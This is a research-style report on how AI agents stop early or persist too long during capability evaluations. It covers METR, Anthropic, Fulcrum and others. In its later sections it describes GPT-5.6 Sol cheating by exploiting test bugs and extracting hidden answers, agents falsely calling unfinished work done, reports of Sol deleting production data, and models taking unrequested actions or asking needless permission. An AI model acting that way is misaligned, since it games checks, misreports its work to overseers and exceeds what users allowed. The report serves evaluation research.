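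METR called these findings preliminary and the comparison imperfect. For infrastructure reasons, it couldn't run Codex on exactly the same tasks as the main evaluation, though it expected the results to be reasonably comparable. The choice of tasks can matter a lot. When METR moved to a larger task suite and new evaluation software in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, a factor of about 1.6. The two scaffolds differed by a factor of at least 2.7, so different tasks could plausibly explain part of that gap but probably not all of it.

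METR suspected that Codex suits slightly different workflows from the ones METR's tasks require. Waiting for a user could be one such difference, but METR gives no count of early stops. For fatal stops alone to reduce the time horizon from 162 minutes to 60, they would have to end about 28% of runs under the formula for a constant rate of stops, or somewhat fewer if the curve is refitted. Stops that frequent would be hard to miss in the transcripts, so early stops may have contributed to the result but are unlikely to explain all of it.

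### The February 2026 comparison

METR compared the scaffolds more carefully in February 2026, using its new task suite and newer versions of both products. It already had results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and for GPT-5 in Triframe. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex using Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, a software package that runs the products inside the test machine and routes their model calls through Inspect.

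METR made two small changes to the products. It added messages showing how much of the total token budget remained, and it made the software retry requests that timed out. METR had to leave out the token messages on one of 69 task families because of a scoring problem.

METR gave each model the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, which could have disadvantaged a scaffold that uses tokens faster. The horizon for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off as token use increased, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary horizon barely changed.

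METR also read transcripts from tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's scaffold, looking for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. This review could raise the products' scores but not those of METR's scaffolds, because it covered only tasks where the products had done badly. METR separately ran a cheating detector on all the runs and manually checked the ones it flagged.

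METR used a bootstrap to test whether the differences could be due to chance, drawing new samples from the original results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold came out ahead, but not by how much. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons is roughly normally distributed, 14.5% puts the best estimate for Codex 1.06 standard errors below Triframe. If one standard error corresponded to a factor of 1.3, a made-up figure, GPT-5's horizon would be 24% shorter in Codex (1.3^−1.06 ≈ 0.76). Fatal stops in 10% of runs also shorten the 162-minute agent's horizon by 24%, when the horizon is read directly. Early stopping could therefore have caused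 a moderate loss even though the difference between the scaffolds was not significant.

METR compared each product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. Codex might have performed closer to ReAct, the scaffold it most resembles, and that comparison would have made it easier to see what Codex's prompts and tools contribute.

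The February result is better evidence than the November one because METR used the same task suite for the products and its own scaffolds. But it doesn't overturn the November result, since METR tested a different model. METR's researcher also thought that GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 specialized for coding, might do much better in Codex than ordinary GPT-5, but doubted that its horizon would be more than twice as long. Earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 hadn't shown major improvements over METR's scaffolds either.

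### An offer to a user who isn't there

At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report on its work and addressed a user who did not exist, for example by writing "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git". METR's researcher took this as a sign that GPT-5 had a poor grasp of its situation, and suggested that the lack of dialogue might have put the model in conditions it wasn't trained for.

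Such an offer may not have lowered the run's score. If the agent repairing the export program has fixed both faults and saved the files, the grader tests the repaired code whether or not anyone answers. The score changes only if the task required the commit, or if the agent left work unfinished and didn't report it. "Shall I go ahead and fix it?" is different because the repair depends on the reply. METR doesn't say how many of GPT-5's closing messages came after complete work, so they can't be counted as premature stops.

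GPT-5 may also have been following instructions. In its Codex prompt for GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI tells the model to briefly offer logical next steps, such as commits. In its prompt for GPT-5.1, OpenAI tells the model not to commit changes unless the user requests it, but to ask whether the user wants next steps such as "committing changes". Neither is GPT-5's own prompt, but if that prompt had similar wording, the sentence METR quoted would be what OpenAI asked for, and only weak evidence that the model was confused. Bolin explains that Codex also needs a message to the user to end each turn, so the model has to address someone.

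Other instructions in these prompts could disrupt an unattended run more. Under the GPT-5.1 prompt, a model in an interactive mode should wait to run tests until the user is ready, because tests slow down the conversation, and should suggest the next step and let the user confirm. In the non-interactive mode, it may run tests on its own initiative. Under the GPT-5-Codex prompt, a model without information about the mode should assume that failed commands go to the user for approval. An evaluator who left the mode unspecified could therefore get untested code from an agent behaving as its developer intended.

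METR's researcher guessed that small changes to the products, such as prompts encouraging agents not to give up early, could make them "perform moderately better", but METR didn't test this. The guess suggests that some runs ended too soon, and it is consistent with OpenAI's advice to include persistence reminders in agent prompts. OpenAI has since given Codex a Goal mode for longer tasks, which uses the text of the goal as both the opening prompt and the standard for deciding whether the work is complete.

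In a clearer example of early submission, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and realized only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR's researcher speculated that the model has a strong drive to tick items off a list and dislikes unticking them. If so, the to-do lists that help organize a long task may also make it harder to reopen finished steps.

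Some failures were unrelated to stopping. One task limited the number of queries to a function, and in several runs Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results. It learned nothing from those queries, and a continue message couldn't have restored them.

### How often Claude Code stops when a person is present

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked on each turn in ordinary, supervised use before it finished, asked a question or was cut off by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

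The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic took this to mean that better models were not the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably also contributed. It concluded that existing models could work more autonomously than they did in practice.

New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking every action in advance and instead watch for problems.

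As tasks became more complex, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. The table's last column is an inference about what would happen to each kind of stop in a well-prepared test.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | In an unattended test |
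|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Agent can usually choose one itself |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Agent can often run the check itself |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Rare if the task is clearly specified |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Rare if the evaluator has supplied them |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | A continue message can serve as a yes |

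Only the last row closely matches "Shall I go ahead?" A quarter of the stops came from vague requests or missing access, which evaluators try to eliminate when designing a task.

### Why these pauses don't measure test failures

When a user is supervising, a question that would end an unattended run usually gets a reply, and the reply may improve the result. The rate at which agents ask questions therefore can't be treated as a failure rate.

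The rate would also change if no user were present. An evaluator can tell the agent that nobody will answer, supply every password and remove the need for approval. Claude Code, by contrast, requires people to approve each action by default, and its Plan Mode may affect how often Claude asks. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. The figures from Claude Code therefore reflect the model, its users and the product together, with no simple way to isolate the model's share.

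Supervised data can understate premature stopping as well as exaggerate it. If an agent falsely announces that it has finished, a study of turn lengths would count the turn as complete, not as a pause. Users also interrupt some turns before the agent would have stopped too soon. Claude asked questions more often on complex tasks, but Anthropic warns that it may be asking unnecessary questions or asking at the wrong moments.

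Turn length is also a poor measure of early stopping. Many requests are small, and a 45-second turn may contain all the work the user wanted. Anthropic notes that METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is based on how long tasks take humans, so an agent could finish a five-hour task in 40 minutes without stopping early.

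Users may prefer behaviour that lowers a test score. A commenter on tdko's Shortform, a forum thread, described giving models a programming task that rested on a mistaken assumption. GPT-5 kept changing the code until it got something that looked like success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stopped and asked. The commenter preferred being asked, but expected this behaviour to lower Sonnet 4.5's score on METR's benchmark. The example is plausible, but results from METR's original task suite give it little support. METR estimated time horizons of 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 122 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, with widely overlapping intervals.

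### Agents left alone on long projects

Developers who leave agents running for hours or days work under conditions closer to METR's. They report fewer polite questions and more agents that decide too early that the work is done.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* described problems Claude had when building an application over several sessions. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Later in a project, a new agent would see that earlier agents had made progress and "declare the job done". A message to continue might restart such an agent, but it wouldn't identify the missing features.

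Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Anthropic found that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it even when a person can see that it is mediocre. In one trial, an Opus 4.5 agent working alone built a program for making video games. The screens looked roughly as expected, but the game characters didn't respond to the controls. A scaffold in which one agent planned the work and another tested it produced a playable game at over 20 times the cost. This was a single comparison, and the planning agent had also expanded the task, so the result doesn't show how much the testing alone contributed.

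The separate tester was also too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, then justified approving the work anyway. Anthropic had to revise the tester's prompt several times after comparing its judgements with a person's. A second model asked whether an agent has finished can therefore make the same mistake as the agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early for a different reason. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes adapting the company's coding agent, Devin, to the new model. When Sonnet 4.5 believed it was near the end of its context window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though it gave very precise figures.

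A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough, so Cognition added another at the end. It also switched on a context window of one million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. Since the conversation still couldn't grow beyond 200,000 tokens, this suggests that the model's estimate of its remaining space caused the early stops more than the length of the conversation did. Cognition doesn't report how many tasks went unfinished with and without this change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

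In January 2026, Lin described running hundreds of agents on a single project in Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In one experiment, the agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models much better at extended work, while Claude Opus 4.5 "tends to stop earlier", take shortcuts and quickly hand back control.

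Cursor's scaffold limited the damage from an early stop. Planning agents created tasks, workers carried them out, and at the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue. If a worker quit too soon, another could pick up the project in the next cycle. In a METR run, a single agent's decision to submit is final, so stopping early could do more damage.

Lin reports an impression from building a product, not a controlled comparison, and gives no rate of early stops. METR's January 2026 release, which did not yet cover GPT-5.2, put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, compared with 214 for GPT-5. That result is compatible with Lin's complaint, because an agent might work steadily through a task of a few hours and still hand back a week-long project too early.

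Anthropic's experience with the same model also differs from Cursor's. Anthropic had dealt with Sonnet 4.5's early wrap-ups by clearing the context and starting a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, and that the resets had become "dead weight". The two reports are compatible if Opus 4.5 still stopped early, but no longer because it thought its context was running out.

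## Mid-2026: experiments on making agents use their whole budget

Cursor and Anthropic gave different accounts of how readily Claude Opus 4.5 stopped, and neither company ran a controlled comparison. In June 2026 a group called Fulcrum Research ran one, mostly on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. It gave agents the same tasks with different prompts and scaffolds, and recorded their scores and how much of the budget they used. The best combination roughly doubled the score.

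### Guessing what a hidden judge likes

Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes the task, in which a judge model scores writing against a rubric that the agent can't see, and the agent has to work out what earns high scores. In these experiments the agent submitted a prompt for writing poems. Another model wrote poems from the prompt, the judge scored them, and the agent studied the scores and submitted a revised prompt. The agent had a fixed number of labels, and each scored poem used one. At the end, the judge scored new poems written from the agent's final prompt, and those scores decided the result.

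Suppose the judge gives higher scores to poems that mention water, but the agent isn't told this. The agent tries a general prompt, gets 20 poems scored and notices that the best two are about rivers. It can then test a prompt that asks for rivers. It also chooses how many poems to test in each batch. A batch of 10 uses few labels, but one or two lucky poems can make a bad prompt look good. The average is reliable with a batch of 500, but that uses many labels.

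Fulcrum used Opus 4.6 as both the agent and the judge, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the poems. It created five judges with different rubrics and gave agents between 100 and 10,000 labels.

The task is useful for studying early stopping because it has no obvious end. An agent fixing a program has a good reason to submit once the tests pass, but an agent whose poems average 5 when 9 is possible still has plenty to do and gains nothing by leaving labels unused.

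### How long an agent works and how much it learns

Fulcrum distinguishes propensity, which is how much of its budget an agent uses, from efficiency, which is how much the agent gains from each unit. If one agent gains three points from 3,000 labels and another gains the same amount from 9,000, the first needs a reason to keep going, while the second needs better experiments.

When Fulcrum raised the label budget, agents used more labels but a smaller share of the budget. They used nearly all of the small budgets. One agent with a budget of 10,000 labels used 3,400, then declared that it had exhausted every productive approach.

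*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether a bigger budget would help agents that had to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts. The scaffold had cut off 21 of 60 runs for exceeding the budget. When those runs were repeated without the cutoff, some agents improved substantially, but the artifacts still generally performed worse than the underlying models used directly. The cutoff had not been what limited Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which often marked its task complete early.

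In their analysis of AutoLab, Zheng and colleagues made nearly the same split as Fulcrum, and it reversed the ranking of some models. The table shows five of their seven models. Gain is the improvement after the first 5% of the time budget.

| Model | Budget used in the median run | Rank by gain per unit of budget | Rank by gain per unit of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 1 | 5 |
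| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 7 | 2 |

Part of this reversal is an artefact, because agents make their easiest gains first and a model that stops early never reaches the slower ones. But low scores on AutoLab often did come from models that worked fast and stopped early. When Zheng and colleagues compared only the stretch between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs were still going, Gemini 3.1 Pro still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third.

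### Telling the agent that a good answer exists

Fulcrum tested two additions to the agent's prompt. One was a statement that the task was learnable, that a prompt with a near-perfect average of around 9 existed, and that a score of around 4 was far from the best. The other was general advice, such as looking for new hypotheses and comparing high-scoring and low-scoring poems.

The message about learnability had a substantial effect at 1,000 labels. Fulcrum also tried it with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and the normalized score rose threefold, from 0.133 to 0.412, a larger rise than with Opus 4.6. Fulcrum describes the addition as a single sentence, but the version it quotes has three.

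With 10,000 labels available, agents that received both additions used fewer labels than agents that received neither, so their higher scores did not come from using more labels. They wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens and ended with better prompts, and they seem to have thought harder about each batch of results.

This makes sense if an agent with a score of 4 doesn't know whether 4 is good. If it assumes the limit is about 5, a few failed attempts to improve look like a reason to finish. Zheng and colleagues define headroom as the distance between a run's best score and what other runs achieve on the same task. In their data, runs with more headroom improved more when they continued, but agents' decisions to stop didn't depend on their current score. An agent working alone usually can't see its headroom, and Fulcrum's message gave the agent a rough estimate of it.

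An evaluator can honestly use this message only when they know it is true, and the same goes for OpenAI's assurance that SWE-bench problems can be solved. Encouragement alone may not be a substitute, since Fulcrum also tried a long, generic instruction to try hard and saw no benefit. Fulcrum cautions that such methods might still work with more effort.

### Making it harder to finish

Fulcrum then changed what happened when the agent tried to finish, or how much of the earlier conversation it could see.

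| Change to the scaffold | What the scaffold did | Result with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Work-harder loop | Saved each final submission and told the agent to keep improving it | Agents kept replying but stopped using labels |
| Submission gate | Saved the submission and told the agent that the final test would unlock once it had used 95% of its labels | Agents used nearly all their labels but gained little from them |
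| Handoff | Ended the agent when it submitted and started a fresh one in the same workspace | More labels used, and among the highest scores |
| Frequent compaction | Summarized the conversation every 40,000 tokens and kept only the latest 5,000 or so in full | More labels used, and among the highest scores |

The work-harder loop resembles an ordinary continue message, except that it responds to a submission rather than a missing tool call. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed it had reached a plateau or run out of options, though these runs had more than half of their labels left on average. One agent called its submission optimal with an average of 4.125, although Fulcrum had told agents that a score of around 9 was achievable. Others answered each request by repeating that they had finished. The UK AI Security Institute saw the same pattern in its hacking runs, where agents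 answered continue messages with repeated farewells.

The gate got agents to use their labels, but they learned very little from the extra scores. An agent that wanted to finish after 3,400 labels would have had to use another 6,100 to reach the threshold. The quickest way was to order huge batches of poems from prompts it had already tested, and agents did this late in their runs. Budget use alone was therefore a misleading measure of whether the gate worked.

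A gate on tokens or time would probably have the same weakness, since an agent can fill either with pointless work. Requiring evidence, such as tests of at least three different ideas, may work better, although an agent could find an easy way around that too. Fulcrum didn't test such a gate.

### Fresh agents and shorter conversations

In a handoff, the new agent received the saved prompt, a summary from its predecessor and the files from every earlier test, but not the long conversation in which the earlier agent had built up reasons to finish. If the agent repairing the export program had submitted after one fix, its replacement would find the repaired code and a note about the fix, and might well run the program again.

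Handoffs helped even when an agent working without them used nearly all its labels. With a budget of 1,000 labels, Fulcrum told each agent that it had only 200 and replaced it when it submitted, until five agents had used all 1,000. An ordinary agent with the helpful prompt also used nearly all 1,000, but the relay of five did better, as did an agent with frequent compaction. The relay and the agent with frequent compaction each used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

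The relay and the compacted agent improved at about the same rate per token as the ordinary agent, but they went on for longer. They looked more efficient when progress was measured per label. Whether a change has raised efficiency or propensity can therefore depend on which budget the evaluator counts. Fulcrum interprets the results as a sign that resets made the agent willing to think more about each label.

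With a budget of 100 labels, a series of agents that each believed they had only 10 did better than one whose agents each believed they had 20, and both series did better than a single agent with the whole budget.

Handoffs also helped without the message about learnability, but combining the two helped more. The combination roughly doubled the ordinary score at every budget tested, and at 10,000 labels it improved the score with all five judges. A more elaborate scaffold, in which a manager agent divided the labels among other agents, did not help.

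### What the experiments say about causes

Fulcrum's results suggest that weak capability was not the main reason for these early stops. The same model went on to do much better on the same task, so it hadn't reached its limit when it first submitted.

These experiments are good evidence that long conversations contribute to premature stopping. Frequent compaction got the agent to do more work without changing the task, the budget or the rules for submitting. Shorter conversations may not explain the whole gain, because writing a summary might also help by making the model reconsider what it has learned. Handoffs are harder to interpret because they also prevent any one agent from ending the run. A model trained only on short episodes might also do well in a relay because each agent gets a short job.

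The evidence that agents stop because they doubt a good solution exists is more mixed. If they do, assuring them that one exists should make them continue. The assurance made agents think more and score higher, but they finished after fewer labels. Doubt seems to affect how seriously an agent works at least as much as how long it works.

These experiments do little to test whether chat training causes agents to stop early. The agents submitted too soon or declared the work finished, and Fulcrum reports no check-ins. An agent that keeps announcing it has finished resembles an assistant closing a conversation, but the work-harder loop also left it with a growing record of failed attempts, which could explain the announcements too.

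These results all come from one type of task, writing prompts for a hidden judge, which gives an agent regular scores and an almost unlimited number of things to try, unlike a two-hour repair. In most of the Opus 4.6 runs, the judge was also another copy of Opus 4.6, and the GPT-5.5 test covered only the added message at one budget. The doubling was measured on a normalized scale, so its size depends on where zero is set. Fulcrum itself calls the results an "existence proof".

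### Thirty hours of "Please don't stop"

The same problem arose in a very different experiment. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) had coding agents control a body on a simulated island and gave them no task. The main experiment had 13 agents, each running Opus 4.7 in Claude Code for 30 hours. They climbed hills, built towers and invented games.

The agents also often said they were done and ended their turns. The scaffold replied each time with "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The system prompt had told the agents to expect such a message and not to waste time in an endless exchange with it, but some did anyway. One agent finished a monument shaped like a spiral galaxy, wrote that it was resting at the edge, and answered the next few messages with a single full stop.

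Strictly, this isn't premature stopping, because an agent without a task can't leave it unfinished. A rest on the island may be perfectly reasonable.

After a few hours, the agents became less active and often fell into loops of idle replies. Claude Code already summarized conversations that had grown too long, but Cloos and colleagues found that this was not enough. They started a new session every hour and let the agent keep its notes. The scaffold prompted the agent to update its notes five minutes before each new session.

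Fulcrum probably had more success with compaction because it compacted more often. It summarized every 40,000 tokens, whereas a coding product normally waits until the conversation is close to its limit, by which time the agent may have been idling for a while. The hourly reset on the island also put every object back in its original place. That gave the agent new material to play with, so the fresh conversation may have been only part of the benefit. Cloos and colleagues report that resets helped but don't give activity rates with and without them.

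### Asking again, or starting again

Asking an agent once to reconsider takes much less compute than a handoff. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested such a request on agents that used websites for tasks such as changing a customer's address. The agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. When an agent signalled that it had finished, the scaffold told it to pause and think again, and it could then confirm its answer or carry on.

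The agents changed their next action about a quarter of the time. In one case, the agent had found the right address in an address book and stopped. When asked to reconsider, it noticed that the task was to change the address and went to click the button. The success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. Using a similar amount of computing for longer thinking before each action, or for a vote among several proposed actions, raised the rate by less than three percentage points.

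The test had only 62 tasks, so the improvement was about three more successes. Repeated checks sometimes confused the agent and led it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. One extra question seems worthwhile for a model like this, but five may not be.

An evaluator can also start a new run instead of continuing the finished one. Zheng and colleagues simulated this with recorded runs. Each time an agent quit before the deadline, they switched to another run by the same model on the same task, and they kept the best score. The average score rose by 4.4 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. GPT-5.5, the model that most often stopped itself on AutoLab, gained 13.4.

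Restarting only after an agent quit worked better than also abandoning runs that had gone 20% of the budget without improving. The broader rule scored 4.6 points lower on AutoLab and 11.5 points lower on FrontierSWE. A stuck agent that is still working, unlike one that has quit, has progress to lose.

These gains depend on having a score for each attempt. When the rule kept the last attempt instead of the best one, it scored about eight points lower than a single run. Many evaluations, including the export example, have only a hidden final test, so a second attempt might replace a good answer with a bad one and nobody would know until the end.

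Replays also can't show what the original agent would have done if it had continued. According to Zheng and colleagues, the *Infrathon* benchmark tested this in three selected runs by refusing to let agents finish, and scores rose by 7 to 25%. That is little more than anecdotal evidence. *EdgeBench*, which refuses early stops throughout, is more informative. Between hours two and twelve, 31 to 43% of its models' improvement came after hour six.

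### More activity can mean less persistence

A June 2026 comparison of scaffolds gives another reason not to judge persistence by the number of actions. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark whose questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model tried every question three times in three scaffolds: the plain ReAct loop, one that made a plan and then carried it out, and one with a planner, an actor and a rater that could send an answer back for more work.

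On the harder questions, ReAct agents made an average of 22 tool calls, compared with 8.8 for the scaffold with a rater and 6.4 for the one that only planned ahead. But ReAct agents recovered from tool errors least often. They reached the right answer in 38% of runs where a tool had returned an error, compared with 57% for the scaffold with a rater and 51% for the one that only planned.

Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the rater. That 28-point gap excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The rater improved GPT-5.5's score by less than two points.

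Only Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, clearly did better with the rater, whose job was to catch hasty answers. With a plan and no rater, Opus 4.7 did nearly as well, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did better. Starace didn't count early submissions, so it is unknown how many the rater prevented. The ReAct agents also had different tools from the others, including a full web browser, which could account for some of the extra tool calls and some of the lost accuracy.

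### Training agents on longer runs

Shen and colleagues also changed the training, which tests whether short training episodes cause early stopping. Dang and colleagues had found signs that they do in agents that learned by imitating a stronger model. Shen and colleagues' agents instead learned from their own attempts, using only those that succeeded within a fixed number of steps.

When training runs were limited to five steps, every success was short, so the agent learned only from short runs. It improved quickly, then got worse, and in tests it often finished too early even though it was allowed many more steps. With a limit of 20 steps, successful runs included a lot of wandering, and early in training the agent picked up habits such as going back or trying random links.

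The researchers' solution was to raise the limit during training, from 10 steps to 20 and then 30. The resulting agent succeeded 64.8% of the time on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites. An agent trained with a constant limit of 10 steps reached 59.1%, and one with a constant limit of 30 reached only 45.2%, below the 55.8% measured before any training. Evidently, agents need to learn how to use extra steps as well as being allowed to take them.

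This is the best experimental support so far for the explanation based on short episodes, but Shen and colleagues didn't count the early finishes they observed, and they trained only one small model, on web tasks. Their improved agent also still made hasty submissions. When asked for a software project created in 2022, it found one from 2021, noted that this didn't meet the requirement, and submitted it anyway.

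### The untested sentence

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the simplest remedy for check-ins, a sentence in the prompt saying that no user is available. Cloos and colleagues came closest by telling agents about the automatic reply, but they didn't measure what the warning changed. A proper test would add the sentence to a random half of otherwise identical runs, then compare check-ins, early submissions and scores.

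Such a test would now be hard to run on the newest models because plain check-ins have become rare. Zheng and colleagues sorted the final messages of 443 AutoLab runs that agents had ended themselves. In only 1.6% of them, about seven runs, was the agent waiting for an absent user's approval. In another 5.0% the agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, and in 4.3% it wrote a tool call as ordinary text. These accidental stops often ended runs that could have scored higher. In about two thirds of them, another run by the same model on the same task scored higher, compared with about 40% when the agent had claimed to be finished.

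If the added sentence halved a check-in rate of 1.6%, an evaluator would need about 2,900 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the model checked in during 20% of its runs, about 200 runs in each group would be enough to detect a halving. Testing the sentence on an older model with a higher check-in rate would therefore take far fewer runs, although the result might not apply to its successors.

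## Second half of 2026: agents that go on too long

By mid-2026 the newest agents rarely stopped to ask an absent user for permission, but evaluators had trouble scoring agents that cheated. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its time horizon came out at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Developers were also writing more advice about agents doing things nobody had asked for.

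### One model, three time horizons

METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold.

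The tasks came from the suite that METR had enlarged from 170 to 228 tasks in January. METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure, but for Sol it also calculated the results under two other scoring rules.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
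| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. In May, it had already added a notice to its results that the suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A hypothetical example shows why the scoring of cheating matters so much. Suppose an agent attempts ten very long tasks, solving three properly, cheating on five and failing two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and the fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere among the shorter tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the curve is still above 50% at the end of the suite, so the horizon is an extrapolation. Leaving out the five cheating runs gives 60%, but that assumes the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. For Sol, excluding the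 cheating runs left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

Early stops have a much smaller calculated effect. In the earlier worked examples, stopping 10% of runs changed the 50% horizons by a factor of 1.7 at most, whereas the highest and lowest figures for Sol differ by a factor of about 24. If Sol's curve had the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, fatal stops would have to end about 46% of its runs to shorten the horizon that much. The exact ratio means little because 270 hours is far outside the range the tasks cover, but even the interval around METR's usual estimate spans a factor of eight. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR had warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as models solved more of the suite.

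METR therefore based its safety judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. Seven months earlier, the time horizon had been a main part of METR's argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Cheating without persistence, and persistence without cheating

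METR draws no link between Sol's cheating and persistence, and the two are separate faults. An agent that opens a file of answers on its first step cheats without persisting, while one that repeats a useless command until its tokens run out persists too long without breaking any rule. Cheating can even resemble early submission, because in both cases the agent submits something without doing the work.

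Persistence reminders may also encourage cheating. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and persistence reminders are part of such prompts. An agent that has run out of honest approaches and has been told not to give up may be more inclined to look for a loophole. This is a guess, but an evaluator could test it by running the same impossible tasks with and without the reminder and counting how often the agent cheats and how often it stops.

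When agents got stuck in loops on practice machines in 2023, over-persistence mostly wasted tokens. It can do more damage when an agent has access to something valuable. A July 2026 eWeek article on METR's evaluation mentioned developers' reports that Sol had deleted files and production data. These reports are weak evidence about the model's habits, because they did not establish a common defect and some of the developers had given the agent extensive permissions. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had gone beyond routine instructions and said this could be over-persistence.

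### From "keep going" to "stop here"

OpenAI's advice to developers shows the change in emphasis. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI suggested telling the model to "never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty", though it also advised developers to state when the agent should stop and which actions were unsafe. *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4* reports that OpenAI still recommended a rule against stopping early when another tool call was likely to help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* had a section on stopping conditions, and OpenAI advised developers of coding agents to specify when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

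OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says the model "can be proactive and persistent" and recommends defining what each kind of request authorizes. A request to diagnose a problem permits the agent to investigate and report, but not to change anything. A request to fix something permits local changes and harmless tests without asking first. The agent should get confirmation before it deletes or buys anything, writes to outside systems or materially expands the task.

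Those rules can also bring back unnecessary check-ins. OpenAI warns that repeating phrases like "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe steps the user obviously expects, so it recommends stating each rule once. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut token use by 41 to 66%. OpenAI doesn't attribute those gains to fewer approval requests, but they are a reason not to repeat reminders to stop or continue.

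Anthropic's advice for its Claude 5 models covers both stopping too early and doing too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that deep into a long session, the model in rare cases writes "I'll now run X" without making the tool call, or asks for permission it doesn't need. It also says that Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making a backup copy of a code branch.

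Long sessions can also lead Fable 5 to suggest starting a new session or to trim its own work, much as Sonnet 4.5 did when it estimated that its context was running out. Anthropic says a visible countdown of remaining tokens is the most common trigger and recommends hiding it where possible. METR shows agents the count to discourage hasty submissions, but this might have the opposite effect on a model like Fable 5. An evaluator who has to show the count could add the reassurance Anthropic suggests, that the model has ample context left.

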